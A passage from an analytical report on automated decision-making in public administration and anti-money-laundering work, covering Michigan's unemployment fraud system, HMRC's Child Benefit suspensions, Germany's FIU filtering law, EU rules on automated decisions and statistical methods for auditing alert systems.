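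Other sources mix these numbers up. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but in May 2017 the agency gave that as the number of people whose cases it was reviewing, rightly accused or not. Clay attributes the 93 per cent figure to Michigan's Auditor General, but it came from the agency's own review. The Auditor General's audit produced a similar figure by looking at appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the misrepresentation findings that people appealed, though people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

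In most of the reversals, according to the Talent Investment Agency, claimants had still received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 per cent therefore measures how often the state wrongly called someone a fraudster. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake owed $1,000, but a fraud finding could raise that to $5,000.

### Findings that involved staff

The error rate was 85 per cent without human involvement and 44 per cent with it, but human involvement may not have caused the difference. The cases were not assigned at random, and those that reached an investigator may have been stronger from the start. The agency was also judging its own earlier work, and the results exclude 4,955 cases that had already been appealed.

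Staff involvement could also be minimal. Employees opened both of Cole's cases, but the software then moved each one from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the system had logged them as automatic. They were logged seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

When staff made the decision themselves, they applied the same logic trees. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's file. The agency sent her questionnaire to an old address, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She then gave her new address when she phoned about something else, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and two weeks later the agency issued another finding of fraud. Davison won her appeal in 2017, after the state had taken her tax refund. The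 District Court reasoned that even if employees were involved at every step, the claimants could still complain that the state had taken their property without a fair process.

### The court rulings and the $20 million settlement

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept collecting the debts they had created, in Mendyk's case until July 2016. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting unless staff had reviewed and upheld the individual finding, the Associated Press reported. A new state law that month barred fraud findings without human verification. Federal rules already required a public employee to establish the facts and decide eligibility, so the law largely restated an existing duty and would not have helped Davison.

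The federal courts focused more on when claimants got a hearing than on who had made the decision. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the claimants' suit against agency officials proceed. The claimants alleged that the state had cut off their benefits and seized their wages and tax refunds without a prior hearing, and the court held that any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful.

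When the Sixth Circuit decided *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* in 2023, the evidence showed that the four remaining claimants had all stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The agency had issued notices that allowed 30 days to appeal, and it took money only months or years later. The court gave the last two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had made clear that such a procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the procedure was lawful or whether the notices had reached the people accused.

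Claimants did better in the state courts. Grant Bauserman was entitled to every benefit he received, but the agency billed him $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund while the protest was pending. Three months later it declared the finding void and returned the money. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution if they proved their allegations.

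The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reports that the class had about 3,200 people, which comes to about $6,250 each before any legal fees. The class was small because of a 2019 ruling on time limits. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* explains that the ruling limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded anyone who first lost money in the system's first 17 months. The settlement is separate from the $20.8 million in refunds that the agency announced in 2017.

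### Britain's travel data checks

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Some parents move abroad and keep receiving the benefit. HMRC used the Home Office's air passenger records to find them. These records show who was booked to travel, so a parent who cancels a trip at the last minute can appear to have left the country.

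*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes a pilot that ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office searched a random sample of 200,000 claimants for people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked PAYE payroll records and dropped 527 people who appeared to be still working in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656. It suspended their payments immediately, again before hearing from the families, and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

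HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a working-level meeting, HMRC had moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped, without formally assessing the risks. Two other changes made matters worse. People who had travelled to most of Europe now received an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. The travel records also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

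By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. As calls and press reports mounted, it stopped opening enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on everyone affected and let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office compared the results as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
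| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In a September letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that by 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) had earlier reported that HMRC had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December, but HMRC has since corrected its data and now counts about 12,800 people as confirmed eligible by then. Some of those who confirmed their eligibility by telephone may not have been eligible, because HMRC did not ask them for documents.

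HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected from the first year. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. People had to come forward and show loss or distress to receive anything, but HMRC cites the low total as a sign that claimants' experience was not so bad. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

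### What "no automated decisions" is worth

In November 2025 Marks assured MPs that "no automated decisions are taken by HMRC to end entitlement to Child Benefit", in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). This may well be accurate, but it leaves out the suspension of payments, which caused most of the harm. HMRC never decided to end the entitlement of most of the 14,400 eligible claimants, who lost money because it suspended their payments while it reviewed their cases.

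HMRC gave the National Audit Office a broader assurance that staff also opened the enquiries and suspended the payments by hand. But those staff seem to have had little to decide. They had a travel record and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died, and HMRC had postponed the payroll check. The procedure was to suspend payment whenever an enquiry opened, and staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week. HMRC said staff could consider circumstances such as a request for more time, but claimants did not know about the enquiry until their payments had stopped, so they could not ask before then.

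An employee who suspended every payment as instructed would probably fail the ICO's draft test of meaningful involvement. But the draft came after these events, and some staff may have had more freedom than HMRC described.

Human decisions were more useful at the end of the process, when staff read the evidence that claimants sent in and claimants could ask for a reconsideration. The number classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as the results of those requests came in. But if a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the payments, and the employee who ended them had no evidence from the family to consider. Michigan also drew a conclusion when claimants did not reply, but it went much further and labelled them fraudsters.

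### Bad data, no reviewer or no hearing

The harm in both episodes had several causes, which need different remedies. People often blame the lack of a human check, but each agency also relied on misleading data and acted before it had heard from the person affected.

Northern Ireland gives the clearest example of bad data. Residents who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border had no recorded return, so they would have appeared to be still abroad to an employee who checked only the travel record. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there and 744 of them (90 per cent) were eligible, compared with about 61 per cent in the rollout as a whole.

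In Michigan, wage averaging did similar damage. By May 2017 the state had overturned 6,872 findings that involved staff, 72 per cent of them because of averaging. The averaging cases made up about a third of all the staff-assisted findings it had reviewed by then. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the state dropped these findings unless an employer could supply wages for each week. Some of these claimants may have been hiding income, but the state could no longer show it. More examiners would have made little difference while they all followed the averaging rule.

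The lack of human review explains less of the harm in Britain than the publicity suggests. The later payroll check cleared 5,327 people, about 38 per cent of those known to be eligible by April 2026. If experienced staff had made that check first, most of them would probably have kept their payments. The other 8,829 would still have lost theirs, unless the fuller check had found something that the simpler one missed. Payroll records do not cover self-employed people, for instance, and may not include a parent at home with a baby.

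HMRC had to ask such families whether they were eligible. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff and the payroll check in place, 39 per cent of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible. Reviewers could not have avoided this by studying the files more carefully, because the files did not show whether these people were eligible.

Michigan had the same problem on a smaller scale. In 15 per cent of the staff-assisted reversals, the agency changed its decision after it reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the decision but nobody had taken it into account. Bank of America had some reason to freeze benefit cards quickly, but Michigan was often pursuing benefits it had paid years before, so it had no comparable reason to give people only ten days to reply.

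### Asking before stopping the money

HMRC restarted its enquiries in March 2026, and it now contacts claimants before suspending payments instead of after. Claimants have at least a month to reply before a suspension, and another month before a final decision. Staff check payroll records first. HMRC has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the travel data, excluded Northern Ireland residents who travelled to the Republic, and removed cases in which the child was born after the parent's absence. It asks most people for two kinds of evidence instead of four and accepts documents online. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case.

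Waiting a month costs the state a modest amount, because ineligible families are paid for longer. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout had claimed for two children, an extra month at this year's rates would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC says it saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover the money, though that may be difficult when the family has moved abroad.

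By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, nearly half of them as ineligible. That is better than the 39 per cent in the first rollout, but it is too early to compare the two because eligible claimants tend to reply quickly, while ineligible ones often do not reply. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent at the end of December to 41 per cent two months later.

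Marks expects the savings over five years to fall short of the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To limit the shortfall, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel records. It did this by accident in 2025, which made it more likely to investigate parents over absences before their child was born. This time it plans to exclude absences before the benefit award.

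## Police and financial intelligence units

After a bank files a suspicious activity report, the state has to decide whether anyone will act on it. Germany's FIU uses software to do the first sorting. It received 374,693 reports in 2025 and sent 67,024 analyses to police, prosecutors and other authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a summary of the unit's figures. That is one analysis for every 5.6 reports, compared with one for every three in 2024. An analysis can combine several reports, so the ratio doesn't show exactly how many reports were not passed on.

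Financial intelligence units (FIUs) have used software to sort reports for decades. In 1993 FinCEN introduced an artificial intelligence system that linked and scored reports of large cash transactions. Senator and colleagues wrote in 1995 that it handled about 200,000 transactions a week and had led to more than 400 reports for investigators, covering about $1 billion. Analysts chose which leads to pursue, but the software's ranking guided what they looked at.

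### Reports that went no further

Germany's financial intelligence unit moved into the customs service in 2017 and soon received more reports than its staff could handle. In 2019 it passed 17,565 of 114,915 reports to prosecutors, according to *Neue Behörden, alte Probleme*, a critical article on German anti-laundering law. From early 2020 it concentrated on reports that seemed to involve money laundering or terrorist financing. It called this a risk-based approach, but the law at the time required it to check reports for links to any crime.

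That year prosecutors in Osnabrück began to investigate whether the FIU had obstructed justice by holding reports back. Euronews (2021) reports that the case began when a bank told the FIU about payments to Africa of more than €1 million, which the bank thought might involve arms and drug trafficking and terrorist financing. The FIU noted the report but did not forward it. Investigators searched the unit in 2020 and the federal finance and justice ministries in September 2021. According to an official answer to the state parliament of Lower Saxony (Landtag Niedersachsen), material seized at the FIU had pointed to extensive email correspondence between the unit and the ministries about the risk-based approach. The inquiry appears to have ended in 2023 without charges.

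The dispute was therefore about a policy for choosing reports as well as one analyst's mistake. A filter applies such a policy to every report, so an error in the policy recurs whenever a similar report arrives.

The FIU also received about 1,000 reports about Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after a huge accounting fraud. Vixio's *German FIU Under Money Laundering Suspicion* cites a newspaper's finding that 97 of them were relevant to the scandal and that the unit forwarded only a fraction. The relevance of those 97 reports is easier to see now than it was before the collapse, but missing the country's largest fraud still points to a serious problem with the unit's filter.

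In March 2022 the head of the FIU told a parliamentary committee that it had no backlog, and largely credited the risk-based approach and a system called FIU Analytics. The law firm Freshfields' article *How the FIU's innovation and risk-based approach are tackling money laundering* (2022) describes the system as AI-led and states that the FIU received over 300,000 reports the previous year and passed on more than 44,000. An FIU can clear a backlog by analysing reports or by deciding not to analyse them, so the lack of a backlog is weak evidence that it sorts reports well.

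### What the German law requires

Germany changed the law in November 2023, after several backlogs and the raid (Vedrenne, *After Years of Turmoil, Germany Seeks to Reinvigorate, Modernize FIU*). The new law, *Gesetz zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), lets the FIU use automated analysis to pick out relevant reports, but an official must initiate every referral to prosecutors.

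Germany's FIU can set a report aside without an official looking at it. The explanatory notes in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023) state that the unit need not go beyond an automated comparison with its databases and the filter. The design keeps a human in the loop only for referrals.

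The law also requires the FIU to test its filter regularly, including on a random selection of cases, and to consult law enforcement and the intelligence services on the filter's criteria. The federal data protection commissioner inspects the data processing at least every two years. The software may not use biometric data, material from telephone taps or data that the intelligence services originally collected. The law also bans self-learning systems that can judge by themselves how dangerous a person is. The German government attributes that ban to a Constitutional Court ruling of February 2023 and states in its notes that other self-learning systems are allowed.

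The Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) set the first criteria in December 2023 and evaluated them with its partner authorities in May 2024, according to its *Jahresbericht 2024*. Outsiders have little information, since the law forbids publishing details that could endanger the FIU's work, and PayTechLaw notes that the 2025 report contains no information on structural misjudgements. Criminals would learn very little from an overall error rate based on the random checks, so the FIU could probably publish one.

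Even careful random checks will miss some mistakes. The 2024 report describes a case that began in February of that year, when a bank reported a customer whom the authorities already knew. The FIU found nothing to add and did not pass the report on. In July a tax office sent an anonymous tip about a cryptocurrency investment platform, with internal documents and chat messages. The FIU then connected more than a dozen earlier reports to the same circle of people and traced 44 bank accounts and eight accounts at crypto exchanges to the main suspect. An auditor who picked the February report at random in May would probably have agreed that it was unremarkable. The FIU therefore also needs to search its old reports again when new information arrives, which software does much better than people.

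### From a report to a court order

An FIU normally works at an earlier stage than the police. The research service of the German parliament, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021), explains that the unit collects and analyses reports while only prosecutors, police, and customs and tax investigators conduct criminal investigations. A report also needs far less evidence than an investigation does, as the law firm White & Case observes in *"Unsubstantiated" suspicious transaction reports*. The legal requirements become stricter as the state interferes more with the customer:

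| Step in Germany | Effect on the customer | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software filters the report | None directly | Nobody in the individual case |
| The FIU refers the case | Investigators learn of it | An official |
| The reported payment waits up to three working days | A payment arrives late | Nobody, as the hold follows from the report |
| The FIU bans a transaction for up to a month | The payment stops | The FIU |
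| The state opens a criminal investigation | Searches and questioning become possible | Prosecutors or police |
| The state freezes assets | The money may be out of reach for years | A judge, or a prosecutor in an emergency |

A prosecutor who freezes a bank balance in an emergency must ask a court to confirm the order within a week, but the FIU's own bans don't need a judge's approval. The FIU issued 106 bans in 2025, covering about €752 million, €585 million of it in one case.

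The three-day hold starts when a bank reports a payment it has not yet made. If software filed the report, a customer's payment could stop without anyone at the bank or the FIU considering it. The bank may make the payment after the third working day unless the FIU or a prosecutor has forbidden it, according to official guidance on FIM-Portal. As Freshfields points out, a backlog therefore lets suspicious payments through unchecked, much as overdue alerts do in Brazil's Pix system.

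In Lower Saxony, the state police received two such cases late even though the banks had marked them as urgent. The dates come from a government answer published by kleineAnfragen, a site for parliamentary questions. A report on a held payment of €68,514.41 reached the FIU on 21 November 2017 and the police ten days later. Another report, concerning €708.49, took 57 days. The FIU can now agree criteria with prosecutors for forwarding some urgent cases after only a simplified analysis, which saves time but means the prosecutor receives a case that the FIU has barely examined.

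Britain uses longer periods. A bank that suspects a payment can ask the National Crime Agency, which houses the British FIU, for consent to make it. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may treat consent as given. A refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, and only a Crown Court judge can extend that, by up to 186 days in total. Police in England and Wales can also ask magistrates to freeze an account if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it holds the proceeds of crime or money meant for use in crime. The magistrates can exempt money for living expenses, an exemption Bank of America's filter could not make.

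### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

European police and prosecutors' work on crime comes under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention by the authority.

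The police cannot rely on consent or a contract to justify automated decisions, as a bank sometimes can. But Article 11 is more permissive in another respect, because a legislature can authorise automated decisions and leave human review until afterwards. A country could, in principle, let software freeze a suspect's account if the suspect could then demand that an officer reconsider. Any requirement to involve a judge comes from national criminal procedure and fundamental rights law, not from Article 11.

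Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health. The article would not normally apply when a filter sets a report aside, because that has no adverse effect on the person reported. EU countries have differed over whether their FIUs come under this directive or the GDPR, partly because some FIUs are police units and others are administrative bodies.

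In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets police postpone telling someone about an automated decision if telling them would harm an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A review that starts without a request is more useful here than a right to request one, because suspects cannot ask for a review of a decision they do not know about.

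### The passenger data judgment

The CJEU has said most about the reviewer's job in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air passenger records. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national unit, which compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that the directive already required staff to review each match individually "by non-automated means". The court upheld the directive but read its powers as limited to what is "strictly necessary".

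The court noted that at least five out of six people whom the systems had flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be wrongly flagged. It concluded that the suitability of the whole system depended largely on this review working properly. National law must therefore give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, emphasises. The reviewer has to:

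- check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime
- pass the case on only if there is reasonable suspicion
- stop it if the match appears to result from discrimination
- keep records that allow others to check whether the review was lawful.

If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority that receives the case must prefer the reviewer's result where appropriate. After the administrative procedure, the person affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The person must be able to examine them too, unless that would threaten national security.

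The judgment also excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, summarised this in *Court ruling on passenger data* as a ban on "black box" machine learning for assigning risk values. The court's wording is narrower, since a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged does not change its own criteria. But the court also objected that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had produced a match, and that objection applies to a fixed model too.

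An FIU could argue that its situation is different because airlines send records on everyone who flies, whereas a bank reports only customers it has some reason to suspect. This argument is weaker if the bank's software sends reports that no person has considered. In any case, the judgment is a good standard for assessing the German referral rule, which requires an official to initiate a referral but does not specify what the official must check. An official who forwards everything above a certain score would arguably comply with the wording of the German law but fail every item in the list.

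Discrimination is the hardest thing to check for in a single file. Suppose a filter flags 3 per cent of reports about German customers and 9 per cent of similar reports about Turkish ones. Each file may contain a plausible reason for suspicion, so a reviewer who reads the files one at a time would not notice the difference. The unit needs totals for each group as well as individual reviews.

### Prediction under the AI Act

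Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. A program that rated a man as a likely money launderer based only on his age, nationality and address would be illegal. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If six victims of the same scam paid money into the man's account, police could use AI to trace where the money went next.

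The word "solely" leaves a large loophole in the ban. A developer could add one unusual payment to the man's profile and argue that the score no longer rests on profiling alone, even if the payment barely affects it. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban can also apply to a bank legally required to screen its customers for money laundering. According to the Act's preamble, the ban does not cover analysis of companies' suspicious transactions for signs of fraud.

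From December 2027, the human oversight duties described earlier will apply to other law enforcement systems that count as high-risk. These include AI that assesses someone's risk of offending, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling, and AI that profiles people during criminal investigations. But according to the preamble, systems that FIUs use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A separate exception covers AI that banks use to detect fraud.

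The same score could therefore pass from a bank to an FIU without coming under the high-risk rules, and then become part of a high-risk system when the police use it to profile a suspect. By then the score has already determined whether the police heard of the person. The preamble isn't binding by itself, and its reference to administrative tasks fits an FIU in a customs service better than one in a police force.

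### Britain's 2025 fraud Act

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits, such as Universal Credit, and show signs that the claimant may not be eligible. One such sign is a balance above the usual savings limit of £16,000. The bank sends DWP limited details about the account but not a list of transactions.

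A match can have an innocent explanation, such as savings that include injury compensation, which does not count under the benefit rules. While the bill was in Parliament, ministers said a person would always be involved in decisions about someone's benefit after a match. The Child Benefit suspensions show why the official needs to hear about the compensation before payments stop.

The Act's protections are more specific where the state uses force or takes money. Investigators in England and Wales need a magistrate's warrant to search premises. DWP can order a bank to deduct a debt from someone's account without going to court first, but it must consider whether the person can afford it and give them time to object. A tribunal reviews the deduction only if the person appeals. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which pursues fraud against other parts of government, can generally use its recovery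 powers only if the person accepts the debt or a court or tribunal has established it.

### The cost of reading everything

The German government estimated that it would save about €8 million a year, or about €127 a report, by no longer analysing some 63,000 reports connected with crimes other than money laundering and terrorist financing. At the same rate, analysing all 374,693 reports from 2025 would cost about €48 million. Germany could afford that, so reports go unread partly because of choices about staffing.

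The money might still do more good elsewhere. Analysts who read every report in isolation would not have found the network behind the February 2024 report, and they would have had less time for urgent cases. But an unread report can leave a victim unprotected. The argument for using software to decide which reports to read first is strong, but it is weaker for deciding which reports nobody will ever read, unless the unit finds out how many valuable ones it is losing.

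### A score as grounds for suspicion

Using a score to seize money or arrest someone is harder to justify. German prosecutors sent the FIU 41,743 notices of case outcomes in 2025, and only 1,669 (4 per cent) concerned charges, judgments or similar court decisions. Almost all the others reported that prosecutors had dropped the case. The FIU rightly points out that a dropped laundering case may still have helped investigators with the underlying crime, and some of the people involved were surely guilty. But a bank and the FIU had already selected these cases, and if that had been enough to justify a long freeze, many people whom prosecutors never charged would have lost access to their money.

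English law requires an officer who makes an arrest to have personally formed a suspicion. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996), the House of Lords held that a superior's order is not enough by itself, although officers may rely on information from other people. The payments that led software to give someone a high score could therefore support an arrest, but an officer who knows only that the score was 94 out of 100 is in much the same position as one who has received only an order.

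Several scores can also rest on the same evidence. Suppose a customer has a 1 per cent chance of being a launderer, and a report from a bank multiplies the odds by 20. Two independent reports would raise the probability to about 80 per cent. If both banks relied only on the same vendor's score, the second report would add nothing, and the probability would be about 17 per cent. The FIU's filter might then give the customer a higher score because two banks had reported them, and the police might treat that score as a third source.

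A judge considering a freeze usually hears only from the authority requesting it, so nobody is there to point this out. The application should therefore set out the payments behind each score, where the data came from and any innocent explanation investigators have not ruled out.

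## Finding errors and putting them right

Customers usually discover a frozen account or a blocked payment quickly, and many complain. Someone whose account a court has frozen can therefore go back to the judge with invoices. But a wrongly reported customer usually never learns of the report, and nobody outside the bank learns of a wrongly closed alert.

A bank that judges its system by complaints sees mainly the harm done to customers it has blocked. If it responds by loosening its rules, complaints fall but the system misses more crime, and the bank won't notice unless it looks for the missed cases.

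### Sampling closed alerts

The basic check is for investigators to re-examine from scratch a random sample of the alerts that software closed, without seeing the software's score or reasons. If they pick only files that look odd, they may well find mistakes, but they cannot tell from those files how many others there are.

Suppose software closes 100,000 alerts in a year, and investigators check 300 of them and find no missed case. If a share *q* of the closures were wrong, the chance of finding no missed case in 300 files would be (1 − *q*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 1 per cent. The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the closures are wrong, which still allows for about 1,000 missed cases.

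Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, because the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, or 100 missed cases, the bank needs about 3,000 checks that find no missed cases. At the $50 a review assumed earlier, that costs $150,000, compared with $5 million for reading every closed alert.

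The rule assumes that the checkers recognise every missed case they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of checks:

| Closed alerts checked, with no missed case found | Upper bound if checkers recognise every missed case | Upper bound if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% (1,000 cases) | 2% (2,000 cases) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (300 cases) | 0.6% (600 cases) |
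| 3,000 | 0.1% (100 cases) | 0.2% (200 cases) |

The retailer's fraud analysts caught about 49 per cent of frauds at best, so half is not a pessimistic assumption. Checkers may do even worse on closed alerts, because the software closed them for looking innocent. Checking a bigger sample will not help if a launderer's file looks innocent to both the software and the checkers. The bank can use planted cases to estimate *s*, but only if they are as hard as the ones the software gets wrong.

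Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious upper bound instead of a best estimate in later calculations can backfire. They recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known. If the bank checked 3,000 closures last year and found three errors, a clean sample of 300 this year leaves the best estimate near 0.1 per cent. Planning for the upper bound of 1,000 missed cases would then take investigators away from work where they would catch more. This advice is good for a stable process but riskier against criminals who adapt, since last year's error rate may no longer hold.

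A low bound on the error rate for the whole year can hide a high rate for one kind of alert. If the 100,000 closures are split equally among ten kinds, a sample of 300 contains about 30 of each, and finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for that kind is probably below 10 per cent. A bank should take larger samples of the kinds where a missed case would do the most harm.

### Testing just below the threshold

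Banks use below-the-line testing to look for crime that never set off an alert, which sampling closed alerts cannot find. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes it as one of two standard tests of a threshold. The bank takes a rule, such as one that flags cash deposits between $9,500 and $9,999, and randomly samples customers who fell just short of it, say with deposits between $9,000 and $9,499. Investigators then examine these customers as if the rule had flagged them.

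Suppose analysts examine 500 customers just below the cut-off and would have reported 10 of them. That is 2 per cent, the same as Fruth's estimate of the share of alerts that end in a report. These customers would then be about as suspicious as the ones whose alerts analysts already read, and the bank should consider lowering the cut-off. Comparing them with customers just above the same cut-off would be fairer, because some rules produce far better alerts than others.

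The companion test, called above-the-line testing, checks whether existing alerts are worth reading. Open Exam Prep's study guide *Scenario Coverage and Threshold Setting* points out that this test cannot reveal what the bank is missing.

Below-the-line testing, which reviews activity just under the alert thresholds, will not find a launderer whose payments are far from any threshold, as invoice payments between shell companies may be. Sardine, a software vendor, therefore overstates its value in calling it the only test that covers what a monitoring programme misses. The bank also needs a small random sample from all its customers, and it should compare its past alerts with crimes that came to light in other ways, such as a police request about a customer it never flagged.

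Banks also raise thresholds, usually to reduce the number of alerts. In its guidance *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) expects banks to test any proposed change on sample or historical data first. It also expects the testers to have some independence from the model's developers, who have an interest in a good result.

### Running two systems at once

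Before a bank replaces a system, it can run the old and new ones on the same live data while acting only on the old one's decisions. Investigators then read the cases where the two systems' decisions differ.

Suppose both systems process the same 10,000 alerts and agree on 9,400. The old system escalates 400 that the new one closes, and the new one escalates 200 that the old one closes. If investigators find 12 launderers among the 400 and 20 among the 200, the new system catches eight more launderers and gives analysts 200 fewer alerts to read. Comparing totals alone would have shown only that the new system escalates fewer alerts, which could equally have meant that it was missing crime.

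Parallel running doesn't reveal every error. Both systems may wrongly close the same alert, so investigators also need to sample alerts that both closed. When the old system blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Criminals react only to the system making the decisions, so the new one may look better during the trial than it does six months later.

### Watching for drift

A system that worked well at launch can get worse because the data changes. To catch this, the bank records normal values at launch, such as the number of customers with no occupation on file or the share of payments that score below the lower cut-off. Software repeats the measurements every day and warns staff when one moves beyond a set tolerance. Staff then find out why it moved. If the share of alerts that the software closes jumps from 80 to 92 per cent overnight, the cause is more likely to be a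 fault in the data than a real fall in suspicious activity.

The HKMA, Hong Kong's banking regulator, includes tests of data quality and "lineage" among the key processes in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). Lineage testing traces each item of data back to its source. Even a simple check of this sort, such as looking up the oldest journey in the file, would have shown HMRC that it had received five years of travel records instead of one.

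Drift checks detect change but not error. An increase in cash deposits may just mean that a market has opened. If launderers copy the payments of ordinary customers well enough, none of the measurements will change, and the bank can find the problem only by examining cases.

### One fault, many cases

Software tends to make the same mistake in every similar case. Suppose an update makes a bank's system mistake transfers from one payment app for wages and close every alert about them. The fault affects 1,000 of the 100,000 alerts closed that year, 50 of them about launderers. Once an investigator traces one of these closures to the update, a database search will find the other 999. If tired analysts had instead wrongly closed 50 alerts over the year, finding one would do little to help investigators find the others.

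A repeated fault can do a lot of harm before anyone notices it, but the bank can then correct it almost completely. Checkers are much more likely to notice it if they look at the reason for each closure as well as the outcome. In this example, a random sample of 300 has only a 14 per cent chance of containing any of the 50 launderers, but a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of the 1,000 alerts closed for the wrong reason. A checker could spot the mistake in one of those alerts even if the customer was innocent.

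Repeated errors are particularly hard on honest customers. If one analyst misjudges a customer, another may make a better decision next month, but software will keep making the same decision until someone changes it or the data. If several banks use the same vendor's model, the customer may have the same trouble at the others.

Human errors can repeat much as a program's do, as they did when Michigan's examiners all applied the wage-averaging rule. But a language model can give different answers to the same file on different occasions. A bank can measure this by running a sample of files several times, and an agent whose answer about a customer changes without new evidence should not be deciding the case alone.

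### Models that learn old mistakes

Because laundering seldom has a victim who reports it, developers often train models on what analysts decided in the past, mistakes included.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 old alerts about restaurants involved laundering, but analysts recognised only 20. The recorded rate of laundering is 2 per cent instead of 4. A model that reproduces the analysts' decisions exactly will miss the same 20 cases. It will seem perfectly accurate when developers test it on other old records, because analysts made the same kinds of mistake there.

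The problem can get worse once the model closes alerts itself. If it identifies only 15 launderers in the next 1,000 alerts and the bank treats every closure as proof of innocence, the recorded rate falls to 1.5 per cent, below the 1.9 per cent threshold for review in the earlier example. The next model might then stop sending typical restaurant alerts to anyone, and the records would contain almost no laundering by restaurants.

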